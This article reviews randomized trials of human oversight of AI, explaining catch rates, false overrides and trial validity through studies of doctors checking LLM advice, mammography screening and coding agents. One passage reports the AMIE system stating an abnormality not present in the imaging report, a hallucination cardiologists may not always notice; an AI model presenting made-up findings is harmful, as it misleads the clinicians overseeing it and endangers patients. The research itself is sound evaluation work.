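# What randomized trials can and cannot show about human oversight of AI

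## What does a randomized trial of human oversight measure?

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system or review its outputs, and can correct, reject or stop what it does. Lawmakers rely on it heavily. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in areas it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, law enforcement and health care. The overseers are often professionals with other work to do, such as doctors, programmers, judges and lawyers. The strongest way to test whether they stop the AI's mistakes is a randomized trial, which assigns people, cases or sites to different conditions by chance.

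A radiologist may work with an AI tool that analyses a CT scan of a patient's head, marks regions that may show bleeding and gives a probability for the finding. The radiologist looks at the same scan, decides whether the tool is right, and changes the report if it is not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case in a framework written partly in response to laws like the AI Act. It defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervening, and judges its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. A radiologist's signature under every report is therefore not enough to show that oversight is effective, since somebody can look at every scan without sparing any patient a wrong diagnosis.

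### Chance, control groups and confidence intervals

Suppose a hospital notices that radiologists who use an AI tool make fewer mistakes than those who do not. The tool may be the reason, but it may also be that more careful radiologists adopted it first, or that radiologists left it off for the hardest scans. Assigning the tool at random removes these rival explanations, because both groups then have roughly the same mix of careful and careless radiologists, and of traits nobody thought to measure. Any difference in results too large to be due to chance must then come from the tool. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that people who choose to use AI differ from people who do not, so simply comparing the two groups gives a badly biased result.

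The control group is made up of the participants who do not receive the thing being tested. The meaning of the result depends on what they receive instead. If researchers want to test a warning message but give the control group no AI, the result combines the effect of the warning with the effect of the AI.

The primary outcome is the one measure that researchers choose in advance to test their main question. A team that records accuracy, speed, confidence and agreement without first choosing one can report whichever happened to improve. To preregister the choice, researchers deposit a dated plan in a registry before they collect any data, and readers can later compare the published paper with that plan.

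In a trial with doctors in Pakistan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) made their plan, *Trust or Verify?*, public on 30 April 2025, three weeks before the planned start. They named a diagnostic reasoning score from 0 to 100% as the primary outcome, planned for 25 doctors in each of two groups, and arranged for graders who would not know which group an answer came from. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the report of the finished trial, gives the same primary outcome, a start one month later, and 22 doctors in each group instead of 25. But the detailed analysis plan in the registry is not public, so readers cannot check every choice behind the final figure.

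Doctors who received ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in some of the cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received the unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the estimated difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The interval reflects the uncertainty that comes from testing only 44 doctors. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. Zero is well outside this interval, so chance is a poor explanation of the result. But the trial is too small to distinguish a loss of 8 points from a loss of 20, which would be rather different findings.

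### Access trials, error trials and safeguard trials

An access trial compares people who have an AI tool with people who do not. Most human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes what people can do, are access trials, and Kelly and colleagues wrote their guidelines for this kind of trial. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes one such trial, of 60 doctors in Pakistan who had training in large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Researchers randomly chose which doctors could consult an LLM while working through up to six written cases. Among the 58 who finished, doctors with the LLM scored 71.4% and doctors without it scored 42.6%.

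The gain is very large, but it does not by itself show that the doctors caught any errors. A doctor who copied every answer from the LLM without checking it would also have gained if the LLM was the better diagnostician. A trial that finds no significant benefit from access is just as hard to interpret. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an early trial with 50 physicians, access to an LLM brought no significant improvement over conventional resources. The physicians may have rejected good advice, accepted bad advice, or hardly used the tool, and comparing the two groups cannot show which.

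Error trials come closer to measuring oversight. Everyone receives AI advice, randomly assigned to be faulty or sound, so the difference between the groups shows how much damage faulty advice does after a human has reviewed it. The ChatGPT trial with the 14-point loss is of this type. Its researchers deliberately inserted mistakes, called seeded errors, in three of the six cases. They interpreted the result as automation bias, the tendency to accept automated suggestions without enough checking.

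The 14-point figure is an average over wrong and right recommendations, and over doctors who read them and doctors who did not. Half of the cases in the faulty group came with sound advice, and the doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted it. The effect of one wrong recommendation on a doctor who reads it is probably larger than 14 points. It would be a mistake to correct for this by excluding the doctors who never consulted ChatGPT, since they may differ from the others in skill or confidence. Kelly and colleagues recommend that the main analysis keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

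A safeguard trial gives everyone the AI and varies a measure meant to improve checking, such as training, a warning or a second reader. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports one with 72 physicians trained in AI. All saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that the researchers derived from three LLMs. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

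An error trial can show how large the problem is, but only a safeguard trial can show that a particular remedy reduces it. The evidence that the nudge works is weaker than the evidence for the problem. The trial's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the nudge did nothing, is 0.016. Many journals would accept that, but Kelly and colleagues ask for a p-value below 0.005 before anyone treats a new causal claim about AI as established, arguing that early false positives would mislead a young field.

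### The arithmetic of checking

A reviewer can fail to correct wrong AI outputs or override correct ones, and an average score mixes these two errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the reviewer's task as signal detection, the theory of how people pick out a signal among noise. The theory distinguishes between how well people tell signal from noise and how readily they raise the alarm. A radiologist who only becomes more suspicious of an AI tool will catch more of its errors but also override more of its correct answers. If a trial reports only the catch rate, this radiologist may appear to have become better at telling right answers from wrong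 ones.

A short formula joins the two rates. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. A share *e* of all outputs is wrong, and the reviewer lets a fraction 1 − *c* of those through. The remaining share, 1 − *e*, is correct, and the reviewer spoils a fraction *f* of those. The final error rate is therefore

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

on the assumption that a caught error is put right and that a false override creates an error.

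In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay for general readers, describes an imaginary hospital AI called DocBot, which diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and is supervised by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly on their own. Suppose the doctors catch 60% of DocBot's mistakes and wrongly override 5% of its correct diagnoses. Missed mistakes then affect 4% of patients (0.10 × 0.40) and false overrides affect another 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05), so the final error rate is 8.5%, compared with 10% for DocBot alone. Although the doctors catch most of the mistakes, they lower the error rate by only 1.5 percentage points, because correct diagnoses outnumber wrong ones nine to one and even a low rate of false overrides cancels most of the benefit.

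Oversight lowers the error rate only when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, when the reviewer corrects more outputs than he or she spoils. This formula counts all mistakes equally, unlike Gaube and colleagues' definition. A reviewer who stops one fatal error and introduces two trivial ones has done something useful, even though the error rate has gone up.

An access trial measures the final error rate and the unaided person's error rate. Many combinations of *c* and *f* produce the same final rate, so researchers cannot work back from it to either. An error trial can measure both if it scores answers as right or wrong, because reviewers end up wrong on a fraction 1 − *c* of the faulty outputs and a fraction *f* of the sound ones. It cannot measure *e*, because the researchers decide how many outputs are faulty. A safeguard trial has the same problem. In the traffic-light trial, half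 of the cases contained errors, which gives catches far more weight, relative to false overrides, than they would have with an AI that errs one time in ten.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions unaided, saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, and then kept or revised their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. This average hides changes in both directions, since the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong and the physician had at first been right, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

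That last number is not quite a catch rate because it excludes questions that the physician and the AI both got wrong at the start. The study also wasn't a randomized trial. Every physician answered first alone and then with the AI, so part of the gain could come from a second look at the question.

### Human alone, AI alone, human with AI

On the figures above, doctors misdiagnose 20% of patients without DocBot and 8.5% with it. An access trial would measure a fall of 11.5 points, but DocBot alone would achieve 10 of those points. A full test of oversight therefore needs results for the human alone, the AI alone and the human with the AI. If the human does better with the AI than without it, the AI is worth having, but only a comparison with the AI alone shows whether the human adds to its accuracy.

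*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists read 658 lung cases twice, once with an AI's prediction and once without, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists improved. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. If the pathologists had accepted every prediction without checking it, they would have been right 97.7% of the time, six percentage points more often than they were. Most of their mistakes in the assisted readings came in cases where the AI was right.

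In the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, the pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26, a catch rate of 21.7%. In 93 they ended with the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. The unaided readings suggest that automation bias explains few of these 93 errors. In 81 of them, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in only 12 had the pathologist given up a correct diagnosis. The AI tended to fail on cases that the pathologists also found hard, which limits how many errors even an alert reviewer can catch. The catch rate is also uncertain, because if all eight pathologists saw the same predictions, the 120 readings come from only 15 cases.

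Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call the two comparisons human augmentation and human-AI synergy. Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than either alone. Their review of past experiments found augmentation on average but no synergy. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies, and pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone.

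The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because the other experiments did not test the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues say those 171 may be unusual, and the tasks include writing and other creative work as well as checking. But the result is in the same direction as those of the medical trials. In the access trial with LLM-trained physicians, the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reviews two further randomized trials in which physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

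None of this proves that the human should be removed. A doctor can answer a patient's questions and take responsibility for the decision, which In-Mind lists among the reasons people prefer to have one involved. But these reasons are separate from accuracy, and an improvement over the unaided doctor is not evidence that a doctor's checking makes the AI more accurate.

### What a result can be trusted for

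Researchers judge a trial by several kinds of validity. Internal validity is the degree to which the condition under test caused the difference between the groups. If the radiologists who receive a warning also receive ten extra minutes per scan, nobody can tell whether the warning or the extra time helped them catch errors. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, settings, times and AI systems. The share of errors that senior radiologists catch in a quiet room may not hold for a junior colleague at the end of a night shift.

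A measure has construct validity if it captures what the researchers say they are studying. The doctors' trials above graded written reasoning about fictitious patients, a surrogate outcome that stands in for the harm to real patients by which Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight. Outside medicine, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, criticises research on oversight for relying on controlled studies that use proxy measures and mostly artificial checking tasks.

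Internal validity also depends on what researchers randomize. The simplest choice is to randomize individuals, as in the Pakistani trials, where each doctor stayed in one group throughout. This works well when participants do not meet, but in a shared workplace they can pass on what they learn. For example, a radiologist who has been through the training might tell a colleague in the control group that the tool tends to miss small bleeds near the skull, and the colleague would then check for them too. Kelly and colleagues call this contamination when control participants gain access to the treatment, and spillover when one participant's treatment changes another's results. Both usually make a safeguard look less effective than it is, because the control group has received part of it. Control participants can also open a chatbot on their own phones, so researchers have to monitor what participants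 use as well as what they were given.

A trial that randomizes by case has the same reviewer work under both conditions, with the AI's advice shown for some cases and not others. One bail trial chose at random, for each case, whether the judge saw a risk score. This design compares each reviewer's decisions with and without the advice, which removes differences in skill between groups. Its weakness is carry-over, where earlier cases affect how a reviewer handles later ones. A reviewer who has just seen a warning still remembers it when the next case comes without one, and a doctor who has caught the AI in a bad mistake may distrust its later answers. Guo and colleagues used a related design, a crossover trial, which randomized the order of the two conditions for each pathologist. When they looked only at the first round, before anyone had switched, the benefit of the AI was about the same,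 so memory of the cases probably explains little of it.

When colleagues talk a great deal, or when the safeguard is a rule for a whole department, researchers can assign entire sites, so that every radiologist in one hospital gets the training and none in another does. This limits contamination between the groups, but it also makes the estimate much less precise. Radiologists in one hospital share equipment, habits and patients, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred radiologists from a hundred hospitals. A trial with two hospitals has, in effect, a sample of one in each group. If the hospital with the training also has better night staff, the trial can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the staff, however many scans it includes.

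## What have trials with doctors shown?

Randomized trials of large language models (LLMs) with real patients are rare. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of LLMs from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and the rest used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions. Only 19 of the 1,048 were randomized trials. At least a quarter of the 4,609 studies had samples smaller than 30.

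The count of 19 leaves out some relevant trials, including those that used written cases, like the ones in Pakistan, and those that tested AI tools other than LLMs, such as tools that read X-rays. Even a randomized trial with real patients may not measure oversight. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026) describes one with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, in which a chatbot for referrals cut the average consultation from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes. This result doesn't show whether anyone caught the chatbot's mistakes.

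Mourão and Juliasse consider the evidence too thin to justify giving LLMs broad clinical authority, and they call it unsafe to assume human oversight makes up for the gaps. They support this with a trial in which members of the public used LLMs to identify medical conditions. People with an LLM named the right condition in fewer than 34.5% of their responses, while the same LLMs alone were right 94.9% of the time. Because doctors know far more medicine than the public, this result does not show how well doctors would check an LLM.

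### Doctors who receive faulty advice

The most direct evidence on that point is the error trial from Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Errors in three of six ChatGPT recommendations lowered doctors' reasoning scores by about 14 points. The doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases and could use conventional references as well as ChatGPT. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

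The scores gave credit for much more than the final answer. Under the trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?*, doctors earned points for each plausible diagnosis, for findings that supported or opposed it, and for sensible next steps. A doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT could therefore still earn a fair number of points. The researchers also reported how often the doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct, which is closer to what would matter for a patient. The first choice was correct 90.5% of the time in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with some faulty advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

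If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the whole loss came from the other three cases. Doctors offered faulty advice on those cases would have put the right diagnosis first in roughly 62% of them. This estimate includes doctors who never looked at the advice.

The trial compared faulty AI advice with error-free AI advice, so the 14-point gap between the two groups can't show whether the doctors would have been better off without ChatGPT. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the access trial from the same country, doctors without an LLM scored 42.6%, while doctors in the error trial scored 73.3% when half of their advice was wrong. These scores can't be compared directly because the two trials tested different groups of doctors and the cases may not have been equally hard.

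The trial also does not measure the effect of training, because every participant had taken the course. The result shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of instruction, but untrained doctors might have lost 30 points or the same 14. Measuring the effect of training would require a trial that withheld the course from some of the doctors.

Long experience might protect people better than a short course. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

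| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The experiment has the same gap as the trial in Pakistan, because these figures compare readings with right and wrong advice but include none without advice. It also used a simulated tool with a high error rate (12 in 40), one reason the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

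### Cardiologists and AMIE

When researchers plant errors, they decide how obvious those errors are, and an AI's real mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested doctors on real patients' records, using an AI that made its own mistakes. The AI was AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an experimental medical system that Google built on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

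The researchers studied 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists, from a pool of nine, assessed each patient's records, and one of the two was randomly assigned to have AMIE's help. Both could look at the original heart scans and test traces, but AMIE had only the written reports of those tests, so the cardiologists could check its work against the original data. The cardiologist with AMIE saw its finished assessment and could question it in a chat window. A specialist in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE's help.

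The specialists preferred the assessment made with AMIE for 46.7% of patients and the one made without it for 32.7%, and called the rest a tie (p = 0.02). They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it (p = 0.033). The largest difference was in missing important content, which they found in 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of the others (p = 0.0021). Only this last result would meet the stricter threshold of 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues recommend. The p-values were calculated as if the 107 comparisons were independent, but the same nine cardiologists wrote all 214 assessments, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

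The cardiologists also recorded AMIE's hallucinations, or statements it made up. They reported none in 91.6% of cases and a clinically significant one in 6.5% (seven patients). In one case, AMIE described an abnormality in the muscle of the left ventricle that was not in the imaging report. When the cardiologist asked about it, AMIE withdrew the finding. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists who oversee the system identify most of its hallucinations.

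The 6.5% figure includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed, so it doesn't show what share they caught. If a cardiologist believed a false statement, the case was recorded as free of hallucinations. To calculate a catch rate, someone else would have had to list every mistake in AMIE's output and then check how many remained in the final assessments.

The study's figures on omissions are another reason to be cautious about users' own reports. In 93.5% of cases the cardiologists said that AMIE had missed nothing, yet the specialists found important content missing from 17.8% of the assessments that the cardiologists wrote with its help. The cardiologists may have left out some of this content even though AMIE supplied it, but they may also have failed to notice what AMIE missed.

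The trial supports a narrower claim, that these cardiologists made fewer serious errors with AMIE than without it. The mistakes AMIE helped them avoid outweighed any hallucinations they missed. The trial does not show whether the cardiologists improved on AMIE, because the comparison did not include AMIE's assessments on their own.

The setting also limits what the trial can show. Nobody interviewed or examined a patient, and all the patients had already been through extensive testing. The specialists who judged the assessments had not helped refine AMIE, but they came from the same Stanford centre as the staff who had. The researchers did not use AMIE in live care because they do not consider LLMs ready for it. The cardiologists reported that AMIE saved them time in 50.5% of cases, but they knew they were using it and nobody timed them. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical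 medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three results on time and found no overall saving. Using an LLM added 0.4 minutes on average, with a wide margin of error.

### An AI that checks the clinician

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an LLM with live patients at 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, see most patients there without a senior colleague to consult.

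The tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual roles by having the AI check the human's work. The clinical officer writes the notes, and OpenAI's GPT-4o analyses them in the background. A green signal means no issues, yellow means minor ones and red means a critical concern, with suggestions for diagnosis and treatment. The officer gets this advice without asking, but still has to judge whether it is sound and is free to ignore it.

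The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to the tool, while the other 51 used the same record system without it. The officers saw 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in phoned the patient on days 3 and 14. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of six family physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, decided which events counted as treatment failure.

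Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), but after adjustment the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks, so 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool. The interval extends from 45% fewer failures to 8% more, so the trial did not establish any benefit.

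The researchers chose the sample size to detect a large effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. In a trial of this size, the result could easily miss statistical significance even if the tool prevented a quarter of failures. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

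### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted estimate favours the tool. This can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates. In an imaginary trial with two clinics, for example, the tool could prevent a quarter of failures at both, and the group using it could still have the higher raw failure rate if a larger share of that group came from the clinic with sicker patients.

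| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Within each clinic, patients do better with the tool. In the combined totals, patients with the tool appear to do slightly worse, because most of them were at clinic A, where more treatments fail anyway. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients with others at the same clinic.

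The Kenyan groups were uneven in this way. At Zimmerman, the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Randomization did not prevent this because the researchers randomized officers rather than patients, and with six or seven officers per clinic, chance can easily leave one clinic with mostly tool users. Officers who work more shifts also add more patients to their group. The researchers' model allowed for differences between officers as well as between clinics.

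Uneven groups probably explain most of the disagreement between the raw and adjusted figures. When the researchers estimated the effect for each clinic, 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it looks, because their model pulls a clinic's estimate towards the overall average when the clinic has little data. The adjusted figure is still the better guide to the tool's effect, since the raw one also reflects differences between clinics. But the result is still uncertain after adjustment. Adjusting further for factors such as the patient's age and diagnosis moved the odds ratio to 0.72, and that interval (0.50 to 1.03) also includes no effect.

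### Better notes, same patients

The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. The raters did not know whether an officer had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Officers with the tool had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), a comprehensive note (1.68) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

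Agweyu and colleagues interpret this as better diagnostic reasoning and better care. But the notes are a surrogate outcome, and the software let officers copy parts of the AI's suggestions into them. A better note may mean that the officer thought more carefully about the patient, or that GPT-4o wrote some of it. Other measures of what officers did changed little. The researchers found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, although some of these estimates were very imprecise. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

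The trial could also have understated the tool's value. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. Penda Health already audits its clinicians regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than in a clinic without such checks. An earlier nonrandomized study in the same network had reported fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with a nearly identical tool.

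Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe, and their independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to it. But deaths and hospital stays were so few that the estimate for the two combined ranges from a 70% reduction in the odds to a near doubling. The researchers acknowledge that their trial was too small to assess rare harms, and cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

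### What clinicians did with red alerts

The same trial provides unusual evidence on how clinicians respond to AI advice in daily work. The panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had shown a red alert. It judged the AI's advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. It judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases and was neutral about the other 40.

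The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response clinically justified in only 284 cases (28.4%). At least 289 of the 716 responses it considered unjustified must have been cases where the officer followed the advice partly, because full compliance and complete refusal together made up only 427 cases.

The Kenyan officers often set good advice aside, which looks like the opposite of the automation bias in Pakistan, where doctors gave too much weight to bad advice. One possible reason is that the Kenyan officers had already written down their own view when the AI flagged a problem with it. They also had a patient in the room and about 11 minutes, while the doctors in Pakistan had 12 or 13 minutes per written case and no patient waiting. The trials differ in too many other ways to show which of these matters.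 Still, the Kenyan result is a reason not to assume that people who work with AI will generally trust it too much.

The review of alerts describes one group, with no randomized comparison, and its figure of 28.4% depends on six physicians' judgments in hindsight of what an officer should have done. It also contains only 42 bad alerts, too few to show how well officers reject them, so a catch rate would be very uncertain even if the researchers had reported one. And because the panel selected cases with red alerts, the review can't show how often the AI displayed green, and so gave no warning, when the officer had made a serious mistake.

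### One radiologist or two

Unlike these trials, a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), varied how much human checking took place. In standard European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022 to standard screening or to screening with AI.

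In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this approach reduced the number of readings by 44%. Using one radiologist for every mammogram would have reduced it by 50%, so only about one mammogram in eight still had a second reader.

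The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Some of these cancers are new, but others were visible on the mammogram and the radiologists missed them. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, but Kristina Lång, who led it, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for them.

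MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means the researchers decided in advance how much worse the new method could be and still count as acceptable, then tested whether they could rule out anything worse. They set this margin at 20%. They found 82 interval cancers with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so screening with AI narrowly met the standard.

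The trial does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The observed 12% reduction has a p-value of 0.41, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Even so, Lund University announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the reduction as a finding. The trial supports the conclusion that, with this AI's help, most second readings could be dropped without raising interval cancers by more than a fifth. Whether an increase of a fifth is acceptable is a value judgement. At the Swedish rate, it would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, in exchange for saving nearly half of the radiologists' reading time.

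The evidence that AI improved detection is stronger. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while false positives stayed at about 1.5%. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% (p = 0.031). This rise may overstate the benefit, because the 76 additional cancers found at screening came with only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused illness. Later screening rounds should help show how many.

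The radiologists sometimes overrode the AI. The Hospitalist reports from the interim results that the AI flagged 490 examinations as extra-high risk, and that the radiologists recalled 189 of these women for more tests. Of the 189, 136 had cancer. If the radiologists had recalled all 490, they would have called back 301 more women, most of them probably healthy. How good those 301 decisions were depends on how many of the women later developed cancer.

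MASAI's design limits what it can show about human oversight. The group with fewer readings was also the only group with AI, so the trial measured the combined effect of removing a reader and adding the software. To measure what a second reader adds when AI is already in use, researchers would have to give all the women AI-supported screening and vary only the number of radiologists. The trial also took place in one country with one AI system and one type of mammography device, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A beginner working alone might miss more, especially if beginners are as easily misled as those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

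At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so its results cannot show what would happen without any radiologist. Testing that would require a group of women whose low-risk mammograms no radiologist read. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, told ecancer that it does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

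## What have trials with programmers shown?

Programmers can check an AI's work by running it, which doctors usually can't do. Coding agents, which plan a task, edit files and run commands with little help, now do much of that work. A programmer who oversees an agent can approve or block its actions, run tests on the finished code, and read the changes line by line. Many teams then put the changes into a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code.

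*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes how 17 experienced developers oversaw agents in the summer of 2025. Much of their oversight came before the agent started, when they set limits on what it could do, agreed on a plan with it, and split the work into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. When they reviewed the finished code, they often took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct, or judging the code by the agent's plan. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

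These interviews show which shortcuts developers take and why, but not how many errors get through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all of them gave their agents fairly small tasks. Developers who give an agent a whole day's work at once may check it differently.

Researchers can score some kinds of checking more objectively than others. They can plant errors in a pull request and count how many the reviewer finds, or have an agent propose a destructive command and record whether the programmer blocks it. They can also run the final code against tests the participants never saw, but passing tests is a surrogate outcome because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. It is harder to score whether a plan is sensible or whether code will be easy to change next year, and time is the simplest thing to measure.

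### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an access trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial measured how long tasks took 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and forbidden on 110. Most developers who used it worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

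| Effect of AI on the time a task took | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% for the measured slowdown, so the trial provides little information about how large the slowdown was. It provides much stronger evidence that the developers misjudged their speed, since they believed they had reduced their working time by 20%, and even the low end of the interval is far from that.

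The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks were long. But they misjudged the effect of AI. One likely reason is that developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they can't compare the two times.

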